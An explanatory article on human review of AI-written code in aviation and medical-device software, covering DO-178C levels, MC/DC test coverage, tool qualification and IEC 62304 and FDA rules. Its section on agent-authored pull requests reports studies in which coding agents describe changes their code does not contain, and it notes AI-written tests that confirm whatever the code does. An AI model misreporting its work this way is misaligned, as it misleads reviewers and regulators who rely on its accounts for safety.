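# Human review of AI-written code in safety-critical industries, and why reviewers' vigilance declines

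## What does it mean to review AI-written code before deployment?

In code review, a person reads a proposed software change and looks for faults before the project accepts it. Most software companies do some of this by habit. Makers of aircraft, medical devices, trading systems and industrial controls have less choice, because the rules they work under require evidence that software works as it should before anyone relies on it. Human review supplies a good part of that evidence. AI systems now write much of the code these reviewers read.

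*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal review to 1976, when Michael Fagan described inspection meetings with assigned roles, a moderator and written checklists. Open-source projects later replaced the meetings with e-mail. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, launched in 2008 and then popularised the pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, posted with a description so that others can comment on it and approve or refuse it. Kamalı and colleagues observe that this process has barely changed since, although AI has changed how fast the code arrives and where it comes from.

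### From requirement to release

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube kinks, pressure builds behind the blockage and the drug stops arriving, so the pump sounds an alarm when the pressure passes a threshold. Suppose hospitals complain that the alarm comes too late, and the manufacturer decides to lower the threshold from 500 to 300 millimetres of mercury. (The pump and its numbers are invented, but the steps are typical of regulated software.)

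The change starts as a requirement, a written statement of what the software must do, and each requirement has an identifier. One might say that the pump shall sound the blockage alarm within two seconds of line pressure exceeding 300. An engineer or an AI system then edits the code, in the simplest case by changing one number on one line. A comment beside that line cites the requirement's identifier, so an auditor can get from the line to the requirement and back. Engineers call this traceability. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) give an example from car software, in which a function checks that engine speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute and the comments in the code name the requirement that set those limits. They write that the link "is what makes review and certification possible".

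The edit goes into a pull request, where a reviewer compares the old text with the new. The reviewer has to check whether 300 is the right number in the right unit, and whether the old threshold also appears elsewhere in the code. Suppose the pump has a slow-delivery mode for newborns, with its own copy of the number 500. If the edit updates only the main copy, nothing on the reviewer's screen looks wrong, because the faulty line isn't part of the change.

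Next, a technician tests the code by clamping the tube on a bench pump and timing the alarm. This would expose a wrong number in the main mode, but it would expose the newborn fault only if someone thought to run the test in newborn mode too. Review and testing are both forms of verification, which means checking that software meets its written requirements. The other forms are analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, and proof, a mathematical demonstration that the code meets a precise statement of what it should do.

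After that, a named, authorised person signs off on the change by recording a decision that it may be released. The signer may never have read the code and may rely on the reviewer's and tester's records, so a problem missed in a careless review can still be approved. The manufacturer then releases the new version to the pumps. If the newborn fault has passed every check, it is now an escaped defect.

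How demanding this process is depends partly on the code's integrity level, a grade that reflects how much harm a failure could do. The grade determines how much evidence the maker must produce. The pump's alarm code would carry a higher grade than the code that dims its screen. Each industry has its own scale. Cars use four levels, A to D, and the engine-speed function above is at D, the strictest.

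Independence means that someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, must verify the code. An author who misread a requirement while writing will probably misread it again while checking. Zinovyeva and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, apply this idea to AI. Their coding assistant lets the developer run its rule checker directly on any code, rather than leaving that decision to the model, because they hold that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". They also warn that a generator and a checker from the same family of models can both miss the same defect. A second AI system may therefore be less independent of the first than it appears. Even an unrelated tool can replace human checking only once someone has shown it to be reliable enough, a process known as tool qualification.

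### AI as the author and AI as a component

The pump could involve AI in two ways. An AI system could write the line of code that compares pressure with 300, and review of AI-written code covers this case. Alternatively, the pump could contain a neural network that predicts blockages from the shape of the pressure curve. The network's behaviour depends on numbers produced by training, so there is no line containing a threshold for a reviewer to read. Evaluating such a network requires other methods, mainly statistical testing on large amounts of data.

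*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) describes the obstacle for regulated industries as a conflict between their need for deterministic behaviour and the probabilistic nature of generative AI. For AI-written code, this conflict is smaller than it sounds. An AI system asked twice for the same change may well produce two different programs, but once one of them is in the pull request, its text is fixed and it runs as it would if a person had typed it. Reviewers therefore have to approve that text rather than the prompt or the model, since neither would reliably produce the same program again.

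### What coding agents do, and how much they write

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code with little step-by-step instruction. Given the pump task, it would search the code for the threshold, edit the file, run the tests, revise the edit in response to any error messages, and open a pull request with a description it had also written. According to *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic's account of its own engineering, programmers mostly copied short snippets out of chatbots until 2025. Agents that edit whole files came next, and current ones run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In March 2024, the company's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

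AI laboratories report the highest shares of AI-written code. At Anthropic, AI had written more than 80% of the code merged into its code base as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

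Such percentages depend heavily on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier statement by the company's chief executive and concluded that 90% held for a minority of teams, while the company-wide average was closer to 50%. Figures from outside the AI laboratories are less reliable. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, a vendor survey, relies on developers' own estimates at more than 500 organisations in early 2026. The *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* from Sonar, which sells code verification tools, puts the AI-written share of committed code at 65% and reports that 76% of developers cannot verify such code fast enough.

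Counts of pull requests don't rely on guesses. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's own figures, which show that 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft. That was about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply that the total roughly doubled or more in half a year, so reviewers have more changes to review, and agents draft a larger share of them. Agent use seems to lag in software that much other software depends on. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found agents named as co-authors on 10% of contributions to a million critical open-source repositories in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October.

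Code review has not kept pace with AI-assisted coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing adopters with firms that had yet to adopt. Agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain turned into extra software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes came back for revision.

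It is hard to say how far regulated industries have gone in using AI-written code, because the public evidence consists of pilots and case studies. At AUMOVIO, nine volunteer developers used the company's assistant on live car projects for two weeks. Four used it daily and four rarely, and Zinovyeva and colleagues have no record of whether any generated code ended up in the product. In finance, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* describes agents working on valuable production code, but it is a vendor's study of its own product and relies on practitioners' estimates of the effort saved. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) covers companies that build software into devices. Several of them have added an internal approval step before AI-generated code enters production, often involving a compliance team. For traceability, one company was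 still looking for a way to record which version of the model it had used.

### The four outcomes of a check

A change is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either objects or approves, so each review has four possible outcomes. For example, if 20 of 1,000 changes contain a fault, a reviewer might catch 14 of the 20 and wrongly object to 49 of the 980 sound ones.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves |
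|---|---|---|
| **Change is faulty** | Fault caught: 14 | Fault missed: 6 |
| **Change is sound** | False alarm: 49 | Sound code passed: 931 |

This reviewer missed 30% of the faults, but a manager looking through the 937 approved changes would find few problems, because 931 of them, over 99%, are sound. A colleague who approved everything unread would have made the right call on 980 of the 1,000 changes, compared with 945 for this reviewer. Simple accuracy is therefore a bad measure of checking when faults are rare. Psychologists instead measure how well a person can tell faulty from sound (sensitivity) separately from how much evidence the person wants before objecting (criterion).

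The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences. A false alarm on the pump takes up an engineer's afternoon, while the missed newborn mode could kill a patient. If agents produce ten times as many changes and every rate stays the same, reviewers will miss sixty faults instead of six. The rates may change, though, because better agents would introduce fewer faults, and tired or trusting reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

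### Plausible code from an author who cannot be questioned

AI-written code tends to look right. Zinovyeva and colleagues scored generated functions and production code by AUMOVIO's engineers with simple checkers that search for patterns inspired by automotive coding standards. In C, the best generated version averaged 1.22 rule violations per function, while the engineers' code averaged 2.45. After examining the functions, the researchers concluded that the gap did not reflect quality. The models put a safety check in front of nearly everything, which improved their scores, while the engineers often left a check out because they knew another part of the program had already made it. A human reader who takes the extra checks as signs of care could misjudge the code in the same way. In C++, where the rules depend more on the company's own conventions, the engineers scored better. The study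 did not test whether the generated functions worked.

Reviewers of a large change also rely on its description, which an agent usually writes as well. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them, with rates from 0.4% to 8.7% depending on the agent. The researchers sorted 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand, and the most common type, at 45%, was a description of changes the code did not contain. For the pump, an example would be the description "threshold lowered in all modes" on a change that lowered it in only one. Some mismatches were easy to spot, such as boilerplate left in place of a description. Project owners rejected most of the 406 clear mismatches but merged 115 of them.

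The 1.7% comes from an automatic score that detected only 55% of the mismatches human annotators had marked in a trial sample, so the true rate may be higher. On the other hand, these agents date from before 2026, and other studies report more favorable results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were about as close in meaning to the code as people's, or slightly closer. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing single edits but worse at writing the summary of a whole pull request, which is the part a hurried reviewer reads.

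All three studies compare descriptions with code, but none examines intent, which a reviewer often needs to know. If a human author left the newborn mode at 500, the reviewer can ask why, and may learn that the doctors wanted it that way or that the author forgot to change it. An agent will also answer fluently, but its answer is newly generated text, and the reviewer has no independent way to tell whether it describes what actually produced the code. Logs can show that the agent never opened the newborn file, but not whether it should have. The reviewer therefore has to infer the purpose from the requirement and the program, and look for unchanged lines that may have needed changing.

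## What does aviation require before AI-written code can fly?

No aviation rule yet singles out AI-written code, so it has to meet the same standard as code written by a person. That standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly prepared and finished in 2011, without coding agents in mind. (Regulators treat the European edition, ED-12C, as equivalent.) DO-178C's rule on software tools largely determines how AI-written code is handled. A manufacturer may use any tool, however unreliable, to write code, provided that the team then verifies everything the tool produced.

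### The standard's legal standing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C, which is not itself a law, through the advisory document AC 20-115D, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so through AMC 20-115D. Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), following DO-178C is an acceptable way to show that airborne software meets the regulations, but not the only one. A company may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for that product.

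The standard lists objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence a company must keep. It does not prescribe a method of writing software, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) points out, so nothing in it forbids using a language model. It also does not state most of its reasoning, so NASA's Langley Research Center, in a report for the FAA, had to reconstruct the argument that software meeting these objectives is safe enough to fly. One step in that argument is presumably that a competent person who reviews code against a checklist will find most of its errors.

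### Five levels

Before a company applies DO-178C, its engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if a given function failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which is aviation's version of an integrity level. Rapita Systems, which sells avionics testing tools, lists the tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure as one in a billion, which regulators apply per flight hour. No company can run a test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so the standard relies on evidence about how people built and checked the software.

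| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Structural coverage of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 | Decision |
| C | Major: much higher crew workload, physical distress | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor: slightly higher workload, some discomfort | 26 | 5 | None |
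| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Umer and Rapita Systems agree on the total number of objectives at each level, but the number that must be met with independence is less certain. The table uses Rapita's figures for independence, which are each three higher than the other commonly used set (30, 18, 5 and 2). Because the gap is the same at every level, the two sets probably differ only in how they treat three objectives that apply at all levels.

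Level B has only two fewer objectives than level A, but twelve fewer that need an independent checker. At level C, developers may review their own code. The standard's drafters had no reason to settle whether an engineer who prompts a model to write code counts as an independent reviewer of that code. The engineer probably doesn't, since one misreading of the requirement could shape both the prompt and the review. It is safer to treat that engineer as the author and have someone else check the code.

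### What the team checks at level A

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after landing to kill the wing's lift and put the aircraft's weight on its brakes. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could crash, so suppose that the software commanding them is at level A. (The logic here is invented and much simpler than a real aircraft's.)

The work starts with a system requirement that the spoilers rise only on the ground. From this, engineers write a high-level requirement that the software command the spoilers up when the pilot has armed them and the aircraft has landed. They then write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information. Here, the program must raise the spoilers when they are armed and either the landing gear carries weight or the wheels are spinning.

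Reviewers compare each layer with the one above it. They check that the requirements are accurate, consistent, unambiguous and testable. They also examine the design, which consists of the low-level requirements and the program's division into parts. At level A, many of these reviews need an independent checker.

The code review begins only then. The reviewer compares each line with its low-level requirement, the design and the company's coding rules, and looks for errors that can arise regardless of the requirement, such as division by zero or a number too large for its storage. EASA recommends addressing these errors in the design as well. For levels A and B, it also suggests considering protections that act while the program runs, because static analysis alone may not be enough.

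The requirements, code and tests must also trace to one another in both directions. Every requirement needs code and a test, and every piece of code needs a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes code with no requirement behind it as a certification finding, even if the code works correctly. Zinovyeva and colleagues found extra safety checks in generated code, and a level A team would have to either delete each one or write a requirement and tests for it. A check for a condition that can never occur is especially troublesome because no ordinary test will trigger it.

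Later changes go through an impact analysis. EASA tells companies in its guidance to consider the items a change affects as well as those it modifies. This would cover the infusion pump's newborn mode, whose copy of the old threshold lay outside the edited lines. But an engineer still has to identify the affected items, and an agent that missed the second copy while editing could easily miss it again if asked to draft the analysis.

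### A worked example of structural coverage

Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The second step is structural coverage analysis. In the spoiler code, the decision has three conditions:

*raise the spoilers if* **armed** *and* (**weight on wheels** *or* **wheels spinning**)

Level C requires statement coverage, so the tests must run every statement at least once. A single test in which the spoilers rise is enough. Level B requires decision coverage, so the whole decision must be true in one test and false in another. Two tests can do this, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false.

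Suppose the author wrote "and" instead of "or", so that the spoilers need both weight on the wheels and spinning wheels. The faulty program still correctly raises the spoilers when every condition is true and leaves them down when every condition is false. The tests therefore meet the level B coverage requirement and pass without detecting the fault.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and produce different results.

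| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate weight on wheels in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate spinning wheels. Four of the eight possible combinations are therefore enough. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

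The faulty program fails test 1 because it keeps the spoilers down when the gear carries weight but the wheels aren't turning. That can happen when tyres slide over water on a flooded runway, which is when the pilot needs the brakes to grip.

However, MC/DC covers only code that exists, which is a major limitation. Suppose the requirement also said that the spoilers must stay down unless the engine levers are at idle, and the author left that condition out of the code. The four tests would still achieve full MC/DC. Someone would have to read the requirement and write a test with the levers pushed forward to expose the omission. This is why the standard requires tests based on requirements and uses coverage to find gaps in those tests.

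An AI system that writes tests by looking at the code could reach 100% coverage while confirming whatever the code already does. A similar problem arises when AI works out what existing code is for and writes the requirements from that, a use Charrier (2026) lists as valuable in *AI-Based Tooling*. If the code contains the missing-lever fault, so will the requirements, and comparing the two won't reveal it. Charrier, an engineer at the avionics software company Wind River, also mentions generating tests from plain-language descriptions. This is safer, as long as the descriptions come from somewhere other than the code.

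### When a tool needs qualification

Aviation software teams use many tools, and a companion standard, DO-330, covers how to qualify them. A team has to qualify a tool when it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires and does not verify the output. How much work this takes depends on the software's level and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

- **Criterion 1** covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that a bug in the tool could put an error into the aircraft. A code generator is an example.
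- **Criterion 2** covers tools that automate a check and whose results the team also uses to justify dropping some other step. An example is an analyser that rules out numeric overflow, if the team then stops testing for overflow.
- **Criterion 3** covers tools that could fail to detect an error but whose results don't justify dropping anything else. A program that measures test coverage usually belongs here.

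The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, qualifying a tool at TQL-1 takes roughly as much work as certifying level A software, and TQL-2 to TQL-4 correspond in the same way to levels B to D. (IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, also sorts tools by the harm their errors could do.)

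A team can avoid qualifying a tool by testing what the tool produces. Teams seldom qualify compilers, for example, which turn source code into the instructions a processor runs. A compiler's output goes straight into the aircraft, but teams test the compiled program itself. At level A, they also do extra verification on any compiled instructions that don't trace directly to the source code.

The same rule applies to a language model. If a model writes the spoiler code and the team completes every review, test and coverage analysis that level A requires, the model needs no qualification. Its error rate is formally irrelevant, so the team gets no credit for using a good model. With a qualified code generator, a team can skip some reviews of the generated code because evidence about the generator takes their place. With an unqualified model, all the assurance has to come from later checks, and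 much of the work in those checks is reading.

Writing code faster therefore saves less in aviation than elsewhere. Umer compared two aerospace projects, one run in the traditional sequence and one in short cycles, and reported that the second took 76% less total effort per requirement. But its verification took more effort, because the team repeated it each cycle and developers kept reworking the code. With a coding agent, reworking the code takes very little effort, but repeating the verification takes as much effort as before unless the team can automate that too.

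Oddly, the table may also require less of a model that reviews code than of one that writes it. A model that writes level A code without full checks on its output must meet TQL-1, but the same model could need only TQL-5 if it just reviews such code. The reasoning is that a checking tool can miss an error but can't introduce one. This makes sense when a careful engineer wrote the code and other checks follow, but it is less convincing when a similar model wrote the code, since both models may miss the same errors.

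### Why it is hard to qualify a language model

Charrier's main objection is that AI output is probabilistic, while qualification depends on predictable behaviour. The randomness alone looks like the easiest problem to fix. If a company kept one fixed copy of a model and removed the randomness from how it picks words, the same prompt would produce the same program, at least on a carefully controlled computer. But that program could contain the same mistake every time, and rewording the requirement slightly might still produce a different program.

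Charrier also asks whether anyone can estimate how often the tool will be wrong, which is a harder problem. To qualify a tool, its user has to document what it should do and in what environment, and then show that it does so. Documenting a coverage tool takes a few pages. But nobody knows how to write down the expected behaviour, for every input, of a model meant to turn any English requirement into correct code, so there is no complete specification to test it against. A company could narrow the job, for instance to translating tables of values into code, but a conventional generator might then do as well and would be far easier to qualify.

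The stricter levels also require evidence about how the tool's makers developed it. Zietsman observes that in a neural network, the training process and the resulting numbers take the place of source code, and no requirements document specifies either. An auditor could not trace one of those numbers back to a requirement.

Updates also complicate qualification. According to Zietsman, a tool already qualified under DO-330 keeps its qualification if nothing has changed. If only the environment has changed, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company must analyse the effects and requalify the affected parts. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a customer who uses a model over the internet may not control which version they get. Running a fixed copy in-house would solve this, but the customer would miss out on newer models.

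Even without tool qualification, adopting an AI assistant may have regulatory consequences. EASA lets companies keep using processes approved under the previous standard, DO-178B, for new software, but one condition is that neither the processes nor the development environment has changed significantly. A company that gives its programmers coding agents would struggle to argue that its development environment is the same.

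Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the written instructions that govern a model, rather than to the model itself. These instructions don't change from run to run, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, name the evidence required and state when they expire. This seems useful, and it might have prevented some of the vaguer prompts now in use. But Zietsman measures the instructions against a framework he designed himself, and a model can follow complete instructions and still write a wrong program.

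### What regulators have said so far

In a discussion paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes deciding case by case, according to risk, whether AI-based tools used by approved organisations need to be qualified. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

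This is nearly the 2011 rule applied to AI, but the word "independently" may make it stricter. DO-178C doesn't require an independent code review at level C. If EASA means the word literally, a company using a model to write level C code would need two people where one is enough under the current standard. But a discussion paper doesn't change the rules, and EASA may not have had this case in mind.

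In the same paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It is referring to pilots and air traffic controllers who work with AI systems, and it notes that operators may trust such systems too much or too little. It doesn't mention code reviewers. Charrier, who is writing about development tools, concludes that a human must stay in the loop until someone updates the qualification standard. The two statements are compatible, but together they leave companies with only one safeguard for AI-written code, and it is of a kind that EASA considers insufficient elsewhere.

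Three other documents that might fill the gap all seem to be mainly about AI inside products. The first is the third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, which the agency released for comment in June 2026. EASA's announcement (2026) describes new material on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may not be present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the paper is not binding and that it covers large language models as parts of aviation systems. Neither account mentions tools that write software.

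The second is a proposed set of rules, NPA 2025-07, which EASA drafted in response to the European Union's AI Act. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation website, reports that the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. It reportedly excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools whose results no human independently checks. If that summary is right, the proposal addresses development tools only by excluding one kind, and an AI reviewer could not replace the human one. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale in *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would connect the framework to existing aviation rules.

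The third is ED-324, a standard EUROCAE is writing with the American engineering society SAE. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and its title limits it to aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning". A conventional program written by an AI model would fall outside that description.

EASA is working on tools separately from its concept paper and rulemaking. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller), a set of slides from the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" on a separate line from the other two. The agenda for an EASA conference (EASA, 2025) also included a workshop on the subject. Neither source gives any rules.

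As of early December 2026, the FAA appears to have made no public statement on airborne code written by AI, so in the United States AC 20-115D and DO-178C apply to such code as they do to any other. The FAA did belong to the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

### Who signs

Several people sign before software flies, and each successive signer sees less of the code. Reviewers and testers at the manufacturer sign records of their own work. Quality assurance staff, who must be independent of the developers, confirm that the team followed its plans and that the records are complete.

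Next, someone must find that the software complies with the regulations. In the United States, FAA staff can do this themselves, but the agency delegates much of the work. A designated engineering representative is a private engineer, often employed by the manufacturer, whom the FAA authorises to approve technical data on its behalf. Large manufacturers may instead hold an organisation-wide delegation and appoint their own staff to the role. In Europe, compliance verification engineers at an approved design organisation check and sign the documents that demonstrate compliance. The aviation authority then issues the certificate for the aircraft or equipment.

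The authority routinely receives a plan for certification, an index of the software's exact contents and a summary of what the team accomplished. EASA can ask for any of the remaining data, including source code, but it doesn't read every line. *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed EASA memorandum from the DO-178B period, described four points at which EASA specialists might review a project: during planning, during development, during verification and at the end. The number of reviews depended on how closely EASA chose to be involved.

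The development plan should list an AI assistant among the team's tools, but DO-178C doesn't require anyone to mark which lines it wrote, so its part in the work may be hard to identify. Zietsman stresses that evidence can exist without being sufficient under the standard, and a delegated engineer can reject a review record that looks inadequate. But a tired reviewer's record may not look inadequate, because the checklist has the same boxes whether the reviewer spent an hour on the spoiler code or a minute. None of the 71 objectives requires the company to measure how many errors its reviewers miss.

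## What do medical device rules require?

Medical device rules give a manufacturer more freedom than aviation rules do. A company must show that it planned, wrote, checked and tested its software in an orderly way, but it chooses most of the methods and often the reviewers. The rules are the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

The main standard is IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It covers how companies develop and maintain device software. *Medical device software* (2015), the text of the amendment, specifies that the standard does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device is entirely software. Validation, unlike verification, means showing that a product does what its users need. An infusion pump that sounds its blockage alarm at the specified 300 millimetres of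 mercury passes verification, but it fails validation if nurses hear the alarm too late.

### Three safety classes

The manufacturer assigns its software to a safety class according to the worst harm the software could contribute to, and must assume for this purpose that the software will fail. Class A software either cannot contribute to a hazardous situation or leaves only acceptable risk after the manufacturer accounts for protections outside the software. In class B, the remaining risk is unacceptable, but any injury would not be serious. In class C, someone could die or be seriously injured.

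The pump's alarm code would probably be class C, since a blocked tube can cut off a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up. But the manufacturer could move the software to a lower class by adding a separate pressure switch with its own buzzer. The IEC standard also accepts "health care procedures" as outside protection, which might include two nurses checking a setting. Relying on bedside staff to catch errors can therefore reduce how much the code is checked.

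The consolidated standard, IEC (2015), marks each clause with the classes it applies to. These are the main differences:

| What the manufacturer must do and document | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan development and verification | yes | yes | yes |
| Write and verify software requirements | yes | yes | yes |
| Test the whole system against every requirement | yes | yes | yes |
| Describe the software's architecture | no | yes | yes |
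| Verify each unit against acceptance criteria | no | yes | yes |
| Test units as the team combines them | no | yes | yes |
| Control the versions of tools that could affect the software | no | yes | yes |
| Write a detailed design for each unit | no | no | yes |
| List development standards, methods and tools in the plan | no | no | yes |

The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, sees little point in arguing over whether software is class B or C, because professional developers would do detailed design and unit testing anyway.

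### How a software unit is accepted

A unit is the smallest piece into which the manufacturer chooses to divide its software. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must decide how it will verify units, set acceptance criteria, and record the results. The standard's sample criteria are that the code implements its requirements, fits the documented interfaces, and follows the coding rules. Class C adds eight more where they are relevant to the design, including fault handling, the starting values of variables, memory overflow, and boundary conditions. For the pump, a reviewer might ask whether the alarm sounds at exactly 300 or only above it, and what happens if the pressure sensor returns nothing.

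These clauses are much less specific than DO-178C. They set no level of structural coverage, and they let the company choose between reading the code, analysing it with a tool and testing it. They also don't require verification by someone other than the author, even for class C.

The standard does require regression tests, which check that new work hasn't broken software that previously worked. These could easily miss the fault in the pump's newborn mode. The old test for that mode checks for an alarm at 500, and the unchanged code still produces one, so the test passes. To catch the fault, someone has to realise that the expected result should have changed.

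The standard long predates coding agents, but some of its clauses plausibly apply to them. A class C plan would have to list the agent among its tools. For classes B and C, the company must identify the kinds of defect that its "selected programming technology" may introduce and show that they don't create unacceptable risk. A strict auditor could take this to include an agent's typical mistakes, though that reading isn't explicit in the standard.

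Code newly generated for the pump doesn't fit well into the standard's category of "software of unknown provenance", which covers components that already exist and either were not made for the device or lack adequate development records. The 2015 amendment also rules out using that label for a device's whole software system.

### The second edition is still a draft

The IEC committee aims to publish a second edition of IEC 62304 in 2028 (IEC, 2026). The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the first committee draft had drawn nearly 1,500 comments, that a second draft was due within weeks, and that publication might slip to 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a vendor's page updated in late October, still describes the edition as a draft. Until the new edition is published, companies have to work with the 2015 text.

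The draft replaces the three classes with two levels of "process rigour", the upper one combining B and C. Its design specification also ranks review methods from least to most rigorous, starting with pair programming, in which two people write code together at one screen, and ending with formal review. Some company will presumably argue that an engineer and a coding agent make a pair. That would weaken even the least rigorous method, since only the engineer can be held responsible for a judgement.

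AI-written code is unlikely to get its own rules in this edition. Jama Software's *[Webinar Recap] IEC 62304 Edition 2*, which summarizes a talk by Christian Kaestner, one of the drafters, describes AI's small role in the standard as deliberate. According to IntuitionLabs, the July working draft puts its AI material in a non-binding annex about software that contains AI. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software* also excludes validation of software tools used to design devices. Kaestner does expect a clearer rule that manufacturers must control whatever they need to recreate their software, such as compilers and source code. With a coding agent, that would mean keeping the generated code as well as the prompt.

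### The US route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both how a company develops a device and whether the company may sell it. The development rules changed on 2 February 2026, when the Quality Management System Regulation took effect. FDA replaced most of its own requirements with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. In *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the agency describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar, taken as a whole.

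The design controls are now in clause 7.3 of ISO 13485. For the pump, the company plans the work, records what the alarm must do, and produces a design and code that it can check against those requirements. It then holds design reviews, verifies and validates the result, transfers the design to production, and keeps the records in a file. The company must review, verify and approve later changes before implementing them.

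Before selling most devices of moderate or high risk, the company also sends FDA a premarket submission. Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023) explains that FDA now uses two levels of software documentation instead of three. The enhanced level applies when a software fault could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury before any protective measures are considered, so it would apply to the pump. Both levels include the requirements, the risk analysis, an architecture diagram, system test results and a list of known faults. The enhanced level adds the detailed design and the full unit and integration test records. Neither level includes the source code, so FDA's reviewers mostly rely on documents to judge how well the company checked it.

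A company still has to create records it doesn't submit. In *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)*, Johner stresses this difference between creating and submitting records and recommends working to class C throughout.

Most of FDA's advice on checking the code itself is in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which recommends code inspections and tracing each piece of code to a specification and a test. It also reports that 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 came from software failures, and that 192 of those (79%) involved faults introduced by changes after the product's first release. These figures are old, but they suggest that a one-line edit like the pump's deserves as much scrutiny as new code.

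### Does FDA's software assurance guidance cover a coding agent?

FDA finalised its guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025 and reissued it in February 2026 to match the new regulation. It covers software, including AI tools, that companies use to make devices or run their quality systems, such as a program that controls an oven or tracks complaints. The guidance expressly offers no recommendations on verifying or validating software in the device itself, such as the pump's alarm code.

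FDA's nearest example to an agent writing code for the factory or the quality system is a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and step through it. In the example, a company uses a debugger while writing software that manages corrective actions, then removes all the debugger's content before putting the software into use. FDA concludes that quality-system obligations don't apply to the debugger, although the company should still make sure that it works. A coding agent is different because its output stays in the program. The company would have to validate that program for its intended use, but the example doesn't settle whether the company must also validate the agent.

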